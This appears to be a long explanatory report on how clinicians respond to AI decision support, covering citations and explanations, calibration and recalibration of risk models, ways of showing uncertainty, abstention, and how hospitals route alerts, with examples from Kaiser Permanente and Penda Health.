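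Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% overall, but it varied with whether they found support for the model's answer in the passages. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases (77%) when they judged that at least one passage supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) when they found no support.

Underuse led to more errors than overreliance in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, although they emphasise the danger of overreliance. Physicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times, and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one 17 times.

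The researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so the link with acceptance may not be causal. A physician who already found the answer convincing could have judged the passages more generously. No group saw answers without citations, so some of the improvement may also have come from a second look at the question.

The software also forced the physicians to read and rate every passage, a step people usually skip when they can. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked through to a source. Citations may therefore be much less useful on a ward than in this experiment, unless the software shows the relevant sentence beside the advice.

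### Effects on accepting wrong advice

An explanation that reduces underuse by making all advice more convincing will also increase overreliance. Chanda and colleagues found signs of this. When the model was wrong and physicians had initially been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they found no support for the model's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought they had found some.

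The physicians' judgements of the citations helped somewhat to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but they were a weak check. The physicians found support for 71% of the correct answers in cases where the advice could have helped them (121 of 171), and for 48% of the wrong answers in cases where it could have misled them (23 of 48). The cited passages were often about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer.

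A rough estimate from these numbers is that physicians would have corrected about 21 more wrong answers and given up about 14 more right ones if every cited passage had looked supportive. This assumes that perceived support fully caused the differences in acceptance. The result is a small net gain in a quiz, but it could be a net loss in an emergency if the new errors did more harm than the corrected ones would have. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in this experiment, which would improve the balance, provided their remaining mistakes don't look better supported.

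#### Explanations that expose a bad model

Some explanations should make clinicians more suspicious. Jabbour and colleagues also gave each clinician three cases with predictions from deliberately biased models. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one such model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, and that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

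Clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw the biased predictions alone, and 9.1 points when they also saw heatmaps. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heatmaps). Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the errors in the heatmaps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

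A clinician can catch such an error only by knowing what a heatmap represents, seeing that it covers the wrong area, and concluding that the prediction is unreliable. Many may trust the software instead. Lack and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and responded that "the model must know something I don't".

The same explanations may be more useful to the people who check a system before the hospital starts using it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted death in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. A validation team with time to study the model can see that its predictions would go wrong if visiting patterns changed, but a doctor responding to an alert about one patient is unlikely to work that out.

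#### Should clinicians see the model's reasoning?

Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking AI systems for their reasoning, and to limit the display of that reasoning in high-stakes settings. The written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and their resemblance to human thought can make the model seem to understand more than it does. Even an accurate account of how the model reached a wrong answer might not lead anyone to reject that answer. Lack and colleagues would rather clinicians relied on good clinical studies, as they do for drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

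Their argument is strong against reading the text as a record of what the model did, but weaker against using it as a list of things to check. If the text includes a doubling of the patient's creatinine, the doctor can look up the result, which matters for the patient whether or not it influenced the model.

The radiology experiment also gives little evidence that showing reasoning makes people defer to the AI. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list of five possible diagnoses accepted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because the list looked complete and discouraged them from thinking of a sixth.

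### Prompts that help clinicians reconsider

Software can point out something the doctor may have missed instead of justifying a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested eight such cues, including unusual features of the case, estimated risks and what other clinicians had done for similar patients. They observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud as they worked through four complicated sepsis cases, three of them with AI.

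One display included a patient's history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this spent extra time looking for other evidence and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. By contrast, the researchers saw no effect from listing the features that made a patient typical of similar cases, although such lists are closer to conventional explanations.

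Mentioning an option also made physicians more likely to consider it. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 gave them. Physicians rarely accepted advice that went against their first assessment, and did so only when something surprising in the display led them to work out a new explanation for themselves.

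These observations cover a few people per display, on cases with no agreed right answer, so they don't show that anyone made better decisions. The decisions studied also left room for judgement. Physicians told Sivaraman and colleagues that they already start antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis, and the researchers thought extra information was unlikely to change decisions that follow a protocol. Extra information could still help earlier, before anyone suspects sepsis.

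Some clinicians may need more control over the advice rather than more information about it. In the 2023 study of the AI Clinician, half of the participants treated the recommendation as negotiable, for instance by accepting the fluids but postponing the vasopressor. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested control and explanation separately on 280 members of the public who predicted demand for rental bikes. More people chose to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes. Showing them how it worked had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Forecasting bike rentals is very different from treating sepsis, but a hospital could cheaply let doctors accept part of a recommendation, such as the blood cultures without the antibiotics.

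### Urgent care and patient outcomes

None of these experiments measured whether explanations saved lives or got patients treated sooner. The participants worked through cases on a screen, with no deteriorating patient to treat and no other alerts coming in. The radiologists had no time limit, and the physicians who checked citations had well over a minute per question, while a dispatcher handling a possible cardiac arrest has only seconds.

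TREWS shows its explanation to everyone who opens an alert, so nobody can tell from its hospital records how many fewer alerts clinicians would have confirmed without the list of measurements. A direct test would show clinicians the same alerts with different displays and compare how quickly patients with and without sepsis got antibiotics.

For now, a hospital has to choose a display mainly by how quickly and easily clinicians can check the advice. On that basis, a sepsis alert would show two or three recent measurements, each with its previous value and the time it was taken, and note whether cultures or antibiotics are already on order. Staff who believe the alerts are nearly always wrong need the local validation figures, but they can see those at a meeting rather than in the alert. A dispatcher has time to read little more than the caller's own words that triggered the alert, such as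 a description of gasping, and those words also help the dispatcher decide what to ask next.

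## Calibrating risk estimates and showing uncertainty

A display can also state how likely the patient is to have the condition. A hospital then needs two kinds of calibration, and it can achieve either without the other. Model calibration means that about 40 in 100 patients whose displayed risk of sepsis is 40% have it. Trust calibration means that clinicians rely on that figure as much as its accuracy warrants.

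Staff may halve every risk estimate from a well-calibrated model because an earlier version overestimated risk. Other staff may have learned that their model's "40%" means about 20% and act accordingly, so their trust is well calibrated although the model isn't. A well-calibrated model also isn't necessarily useful. At a hospital where 5% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gave every patient a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated, and clinicians would be right to ignore it.

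### Comparing stated risks with what happened

To check a model's calibration, a hospital takes patients whose records were not used to build it, groups them by predicted risk, and counts how many in each group had the event. For example, it might find that patients with a predicted risk of 40% had the event only 20% of the time.

| Stated risk | Patients | Events predicted | Events observed | Observed frequency |
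|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 4% |
| 20% | 350 | 70 | 30 | 9% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| 60% | 25 | 15 | 9 | 36% |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 6 | 60% |

The model ranks patients well, since the event is more common in each successive group. But it predicts 233 events and only 105 occur.

Two numbers summarise the mismatch. They come from fitting this equation to the records:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the stated risk

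The slope, b, should be 1, and the intercept, a, should be 0. Statisticians usually calculate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. In the example, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.98. Since e^−0.98 is about 0.375, the true odds are about three-eighths of the stated odds. A stated risk of 40% means odds of 0.667, so the true odds are about 0.25, which is a risk of 20%.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, 75% of patients with a stated risk of 90% would have the event, as would 25% of those with a stated risk of 10%.

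A hospital can't tell from how common a condition is whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease from centres where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, the model's risk estimates were too high and too extreme (calibration intercept −1.04, slope 0.63), even though 44% of patients there had the disease and the estimates might have been expected to be too low.

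The check needs many patients. The bottom row of the table has only ten, so the true rate behind its 60% could easily be 30% or 85%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise comparison across the whole range of risks. With smaller samples, they consider it defensible to calculate only the slope and intercept. They advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test because its P value doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

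### How wrong numbers teach clinicians to discount a system

If a model states a 40% risk for patients whose true risk is 20%, a doctor who sees ten of them will expect four events and typically see two. She may not notice the error, because two or fewer events would happen 17% of the time even if the 40% were correct. But a ward that sees 20 events in 100 such patients instead of 40 can hardly attribute the difference to chance, and its staff will sensibly start to halve the stated risk.

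Halving the model's risk estimates corrects a stated 40% but not other values. It turns a stated 80% into 40% when the true risk is 60%, so staff would underestimate the risk in the sickest patients. Staff can also keep halving the estimates after the hospital corrects the model. If the corrected model gives a patient an accurate risk of 15%, a doctor who halves it will assume 7.5% and may not treat the patient, even though the true risk is above a 10% treatment threshold.

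Staff who believe the inflated numbers make the opposite mistake of overtreating. In the example, a rule to treat at a stated risk of 10% would include 1,000 patients whose true risk is 4%. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that compared two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well (AUROC 0.771 and 0.776), but at a 20% threshold the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the one that overestimated risk selected 206.

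### Repairing the numbers with local data

Logistic recalibration estimates an intercept a and a slope b from the hospital's own records and uses them to correct each stated risk. In the example, the hospital multiplies all the odds by 0.375, so 40% becomes 20% and 60% becomes 36%. As long as the slope is positive, the correction doesn't change how patients rank by risk, so the AUROC stays the same.

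Isotonic recalibration instead sorts patients by predicted risk and fits a series of rising steps to the observed frequencies. It can correct irregular errors but usually needs more data. Patients on the same step get the same risk, which can create ties, but because the steps only rise, the method can't reverse the order of two patients. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, chose Platt scaling, a form of logistic recalibration, because their sepsis and delirium datasets were small.

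A hospital that recalibrates its risk estimates also has to move the alert threshold. In the example, an alert set at a stated risk of 40% flags 135 patients and catches 35 of the 105 events. If the hospital corrects the estimates but leaves the threshold at 40%, the alert flags only ten patients and catches six events. Lowering the threshold to 20% restores the original alerts.

Recalibrating a model that overestimates risk can make it miss more cases if the alert threshold stays the same. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) report this effect in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, which studied a model already in use at five New York hospitals. The model overestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of −1.17. Recalibration on 49,652 patients brought the intercept to −0.07 in later patients, but sensitivity fell from 75% to 35%.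 Liou and colleagues expect lower thresholds to restore sensitivity. Malnutrition is less urgent than sepsis, but leaving the threshold unadjusted after a similar recalibration would suppress sepsis alerts too.

The malnutrition model also overestimated risk more for women than for men (calibration intercepts of −1.49 and −0.88), so the same predicted risk corresponded to a lower actual risk for women. The single correction removed most of this gap. A hospital could instead recalibrate separately for women and men, but that would change how they rank relative to each other.

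Recalibration can also make a model worse. *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool*, a 2026 study of Swiss inpatients, found that the original tool was well calibrated and that the recalibrated versions underestimated risk. A hospital should therefore test any correction on later patients before showing staff the new estimates. Until a correction works, the hospital may still be able to use the model's ranking of patients by risk. *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* recommends this for a septic shock model that overestimated deaths in a second group of patients.

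### Drift and how often to recheck

A model's calibration can deteriorate while it still ranks patients well by risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, predicted mortality was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, predicted mortality had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC, which measures ranking, showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

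A model's calibration can drift as patients, treatments, laboratory equipment and recording practices change. A successful alert can also make the model appear to overestimate risk, because fewer patients have the predicted event when they are treated before their organs fail. Recalibrating on those records would lower the stated risk for the patients the alert helps, so the hospital has to consider what treatment they received.

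A model's calibration can drift without affecting decisions. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues checked models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury year by year at two German hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and they found no significant change in net benefit at the thresholds of interest. Their sepsis labels came from discharge codes, which don't record when sepsis began, so the study provides little evidence on whether the sepsis warnings kept coming early enough.

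There is no agreed interval for rechecking a model. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of QRISK, a cardiovascular model that its developers update yearly. Yearly updates may be too slow in an epidemic. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that researchers checked after every 500 patients, using data from the latest 2,000, and updated whenever the error passed a set limit.

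The number of sepsis cases limits how often a hospital can do a full check. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 4% of them collects 200 cases in three months. If the rate is 1.8%, collecting that many takes almost seven months. At the higher rate, 2,000 patients would include only 80 cases, enough to notice that the model predicts twice as many cases as occur but too few to check each level of risk. A hospital could reasonably compare total predicted and observed cases every quarter and do the full check once a year. It should also recheck after any change to the software, the laboratory tests or the definition of sepsis.

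### Choosing how to show uncertainty

The table shows five ways to present a result. The first four could describe the same patient.

| Display | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% risk of sepsis | Misleads if the model is badly calibrated |
| Risk band | High risk | Combines patients with very different risks |
| Track record | 20 of 100 similar alerts were right | Depends on which patients count as similar |
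| Set of diagnoses | Sepsis or heart failure | Doesn't show how likely each one is |
| Abstention | No score because there is no blood count | Staff may take it as reassurance |

A band is quick to read, which suits a dispatcher or a nurse with many patients, but it discards information. If "high risk" starts at 20% in the recalibrated example, the band contains 135 patients, 26% of whom have the event. Ten of the 135 have a 60% risk, but the screen shows them the same way as the 100 patients at 20%. Bands also need the same calibration checks as probabilities, because the label can still read "high" after the true risk has halved.

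#### Confidence displays tested on clinicians

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. They first saw only the AI's diagnoses and later saw probabilities as well. When the highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. Trust and agreement fell only slightly, by less than 0.2 points on the rating scales.

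When the AI showed high confidence scores, clinicians' trust rose by 0.10 points, which could be due to chance, and their accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. These results don't support the abstract's claim that high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance. Every clinician saw the diagnoses without probabilities first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences. The clearest finding is that low AI confidence made clinicians more cautious, but the study doesn't show that they were more cautious about the suggestions that were wrong.

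Other displays have also changed clinicians' attitudes more clearly than their decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. With the uncertainty display, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither number measures whether they still caught errors in the outlines, and faster review is useful only if they did. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who could see the AI's certainty were barely more confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was certain (7.82) than when it wasn't (7.69).

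General performance figures may not reassure clinicians. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians who saw the AI's sensitivity and specificity agreed with its advice 69% of the time, compared with 42% for a familiar clinical score. Yet they trusted the AI slightly less than the score, and requested a confirmatory test for 45% of patients without strep throat, compared with 30% with the score. The AI was right in every case, so these tests were unnecessary, but the clinicians didn't know that, and the figures they saw gave them a reason to check.

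#### Track records tested on lay participants

Showing clinicians how often a system has been right for similar patients could reveal where it is weak. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 272 members of the US public, who predicted whether people earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases. A second model grouped cases in which the AI tended to make similar errors, and the display showed how often the AI had been right in each group.

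| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than participants without AI. The general statement made people follow the AI more often but hardly improved their accuracy, probably because it didn't help them decide which predictions to reject.

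Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that both displays, track records and confidence scores, gave a suitable warning for half of them and false reassurance for the other half. Participants became less likely to follow the wrong prediction when the display warned them, and more likely to follow it when the display reassured them. People appear to use these numbers, so showing them misleading ones is dangerous. The researchers suggest that track records calibrated trust slightly better than confidence scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

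People can also give too little weight to an AI's stated track record. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants learned that the AI had been about 76% accurate, but their own accuracy after seeing its answers was only 49.8%. Each additional point of confidence in their first answer reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Many of them may therefore have needed information about their own errors more than about the AI's.

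Even an accurate warning that the AI is uncertain may not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people struggled with the same cases that the AI was unsure about, so knowing when to doubt it didn't help them. The paper also describes research in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. A sepsis alert that always reads "possible sepsis, but uncertain" could therefore increase underuse.

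### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction gives a set of diagnoses instead of a single answer. The hospital chooses how often the set should contain the right diagnosis, for instance 90%. It then runs the model on past cases with known diagnoses and finds the probability cut-off that would have included the right diagnosis in about 90% of them. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose probability is above that cut-off.

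Suppose the cut-off is 15%, and the model gives a breathless patient a 50% probability of heart failure, 30% of pneumonia, 12% of chronic lung disease and 8% of a lung clot. The set contains heart failure and pneumonia, the two diagnoses above the cut-off. If the model had given heart failure 92%, the set would contain only heart failure, so a larger set indicates more uncertainty.

The 90% guarantee is an average across all patients, and it holds if new patients resemble the past cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 880 of the 950 others but only 20 of the 50 with sepsis. That meets the 90% guarantee, even though the sets omit sepsis for 30 of the 50 patients who have it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of eye disease screening, also warns that good coverage doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for individual patients, and that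 the method doesn't correct the underlying probabilities.

A hospital could ask for a separate guarantee for dangerous errors, but showing with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of severe cases would take about 300 such cases with no misses. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a method for giving this kind of guarantee on three sets of medical images. The method could certify an error limit of 5% on two of the sets but could not certify a limit of 1% on any, because there weren't enough severe cases.

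A set of possible diagnoses can still include the right one when a single answer would miss it. In the cancer models tested in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's first choice was wrong. One set included several subtypes that differed in the protein HER2, which showed the clinician that the patient needed another test before treatment. But that percentage is easy to inflate with larger sets, because a set that lists every possible diagnosis always contains the right one.

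To check whether the extra diagnoses were plausible, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, compared the prediction sets with labels from four experts who had each examined the same cervical smear images. The sets often included labels that none of the experts had chosen, and matched the experts' disagreements poorly. The sets were better for identifying ambiguous images than images of a kind the model hadn't been trained on.

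*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experiments in which people made better decisions when given conformal prediction sets. However, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that there is no single best way to act on a set, which is a basic difficulty for urgent care. A doctor who sees "pneumonia or lung clot" doesn't know whether the probability of a clot is 16% or 45%, and that difference could determine whether to start a blood thinner before the scan. Calibrated probabilities provide this number, so they are usually better when treatment depends on a threshold, while a set is more useful for deciding which tests to order.

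### Systems that abstain

A system can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong or of little use. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how this affects people's response to the remaining advice. In the experiment, 455 lay people each made eight personal finance decisions. In one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often participants accepted its advice on the last two.

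| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between confident and less confident participants was statistically significant, though the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline among the confident participants. When their first answer was wrong, confident participants who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance in the abstention group rose from 61% to 67%. The advice was always sound, so bad advice can't explain the decline.

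Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, since confident participants reported less of it when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that this reduction accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The comparison also favoured abstention, because when one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation for a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. The experiment therefore better supports withholding advice that adds little than withholding advice that would change a decision.

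Doctors may resemble the confident participants, but nobody has shown that they would respond the same way. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a medical system would probably abstain on unusual patients, including some whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and clinicians need the most help with those patients.

When a sepsis system gives no alert, the patient's risk may be low, or the software may not yet be able to calculate it, as happens with the second Epic version before a blood count is available. A hospital that uses abstention should display "no score yet" differently from "low risk", and show why the score is missing and when the next one is due.

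### Showing clinicians their own accuracy

A doctor who overestimates her own judgement needs to see how often she was right when she disagreed with the AI. The same feedback could also correct her mistrust of the AI, because it would show her which of the alerts she dismissed were right, and she might not find out otherwise.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a review, suggests that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. But such feedback doesn't tell people whether their own decisions were right. Lay participants in Behzad and colleagues' income experiment learned this after each decision, but every group got the same feedback, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

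Asking doctors to think harder about trust isn't a substitute for calibrating risk estimates and showing uncertainty. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten Japanese physicians were asked to judge whether to trust the AI's diagnoses, and ten were not. Those asked to judge the AI diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their judgements about trust were right 61.5% of the time. They diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when those judgements were right and 20.8% when they were wrong, but this doesn't show that better trust calibration would improve diagnosis, because a physician who already knows the answer will find it easier both to diagnose the patient and to judge the AI.

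Personal feedback also needs more cases than most doctors have. Suppose reviewers examine 20 disagreements between a doctor and the AI and find that the doctor was right in seven, or 35%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 59%, so she could still be right more often than the AI. Pooling 200 disagreements from ten doctors, with the same overall success rate, would narrow the interval to about 28% to 42%. Feedback to a whole team is therefore more reliable, though each doctor can more easily assume that the errors were someone else's.

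The feedback also has to arrive while the doctor remembers the patient. Wolczynski and colleagues cite evidence that doctors often don't learn whether their diagnoses were right. In sepsis, the patient may have moved to another ward before the culture results come back. If everyone missed the infection, the record may contain no diagnosis to compare with the alert.

Even a prompt review may not settle who was right. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a test in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. On 11, they split four to three. Telling a doctor that she was wrong about one of those would give her a good reason to distrust the feedback as well as the AI. A hospital that gives this feedback should have at least two reviewers for each disagreement, and report the cases they can't agree on separately instead of counting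 them against the doctor or the AI.

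## Organising the response to an alert

Clinicians can believe an alert and still respond late because nobody is assigned to act on it or because acting takes too long. Of the correct TREWS alerts not confirmed within three hours, clinicians confirmed 1,077 later and never answered 430. When an alert goes to a nurse and a doctor at once, each can reasonably assume the other is dealing with it.

A hospital has five decisions to make about the response.

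| Decision | Option | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | Staff already with the patient | Minutes matter, as in surgery |
| | A nurse who screens alerts for several wards | The alert gives hours of warning but is often wrong |
| Whether it interrupts | Phone call or pop-up | Waiting is dangerous and false alarms are few |
| | Icon or list | The advice can wait until someone next looks |
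| What happens if nobody answers | A second person gets it | The patient's risk rises in the meantime |
| | It expires | A newer reading will soon replace it |
| Which action is ready | A fixed set of tests and orders | Most patients need the same first steps |
| | Treatments listed by cause | The wrong treatment could do harm |
| How to rank alerts | By risk | None of the patients has had treatment yet |
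| | By how much a quick response would change | Some patients are already on treatment |

### Alerts screened by remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in northern California, moved its deterioration alert from ward staff to a team of remote nurses. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Clinicians at two pilot hospitals could see these scores on a dashboard. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser removed the displays for the other 19 hospitals and routed the alerts through the nurses.

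When a patient's risk reaches 8%, a remote nurse reads the record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and calls the physician, who can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then follows the record to check that each step has happened.

The rapid-response nurses have no regular patients. According to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by a US government health agency, Kaiser needed 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital. This is enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time nurse works about 40. Across 21 hospitals, that is 88 posts, not counting the remote team.

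The number of alerts is small for that many staff. Paulson and colleagues put it at about 16,000 a year, or two a day at each hospital. The remote team gets one roughly every 33 minutes. The rapid-response nurses spend some of their time between alerts visiting other high-risk patients.

AHRQ reports that these Kaiser nurses document an assessment and intervention within the three-hour limit for more than 90% of alerts. Clinicians evaluated 74% of correct TREWS alerts within three hours. The comparison is rough, because a nurse can meet Kaiser's standard without the doctor agreeing or the treatment changing.

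In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the system's staggered launch at the 19 hospitals to estimate its effect on patients. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the alert threshold before the hospital had the system. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died with the system and 20.4% without it. After adjustment, including for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse, so the extra attention to other patients doesn't seem to have harmed them.

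The researchers didn't randomise the hospitals, though, and couldn't find what had changed in patients' care. Measurements of vital signs, treatments and decisions about resuscitation were much the same with and without the system. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could explain the fall in deaths. The study also compared the whole programme with no programme, so it can't show how much of any benefit came from the remote nurses. The software also missed about half of the patients who deteriorated, and better organisation couldn't help them.

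### Alerts sent straight to the ward

The evidence for sending alerts directly to bedside staff is less encouraging. Escobar and colleagues cite research by Bedoya and colleagues on an automated version of the NEWS points score. Frontline nurses largely ignored the score, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. A likely reason is that frequent automatic alerts compete for staff attention, as *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds*, a study at a British hospital, argues. The study contrasts this with Kaiser's rate of 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day.

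A dedicated team doesn't guarantee better results either. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, a rapid-response team received the alerts. Patients went home sooner, but no fewer died or needed intensive care. That trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Direct alerts can still be designed around how people work. Stanford Hospital sends warnings from Epic's deterioration index to the patient's nurse and physician together and instructs them to meet and go through a checklist, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. The study's protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, explains that physicians there move between many units and read records on mobile devices, while nurses mostly stay in one unit with a computer.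 Physicians would therefore often miss an alert that appears only on a desktop screen. In the Canadian programme CHARTwatch, nurses also used risk alerts to decide how to divide patients among themselves, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

The main argument for direct alerts is speed. Suppose remote screening adds 15 minutes for every patient with sepsis. If each hour of delay multiplies the odds of death by 1.08, as assumed earlier, and 14.6% of promptly treated patients die, the added time causes about 2.4 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Preventing a 1.85-hour delay prevents about 19 deaths per 1,000. Screening is therefore worthwhile if it prevents a delay of that length for more than about one patient in eight. Screening is unsuitable for a cardiac arrest call or a fall in blood pressure predicted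 two minutes ahead, because it would use up all the warning time.

### Penda Health's language-model assistant

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has published unusually detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to correct warnings. Most of the evidence concerns primary care, such as coughs, fevers and stomach complaints, although the clinics also take urgent cases. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most patients without a doctor.

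#### Advice on request

The first version of the assistant, AI Consult, went live in February 2024. A clinician pressed a button to have GPT-4o, now an old model, comment on the notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. In 420, the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan, and the assistant had given helpful advice in 362 of those. In another 118, its advice removed or reduced the risk. Clinicians therefore acted on about a quarter of the useful warnings (118 of 480).

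The researchers were more worried that clinicians seemed readier to follow bad advice than good advice. The final notes reflected 67 of 115 harmful recommendations (58%). But this comparison is unfair to the clinicians. The researchers checked the most serious cases and found that the assistant had mostly failed to object to a mistake already in the notes. Clinicians "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, while they have to change a plan to follow a useful warning.

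Some of the assistant's advice didn't fit the clinics. In interviews for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, staff said it sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests that their clinics rarely did. It also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. The physicians who reviewed the consultations found other examples, such as the assistant flagging an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

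Such errors were rare, and the reviewers judged 99% of the responses consistent with local guidelines. Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless believe that the errors reduced clinicians' confidence in the assistant and led them to ignore good advice. The interviews support the loss of confidence, but nobody measured whether clinicians were more likely to ignore a suggestion right after seeing an irrelevant one. Of the ratings clinicians submitted, 99.5% were positive, so the ratings alone would not have revealed a problem.

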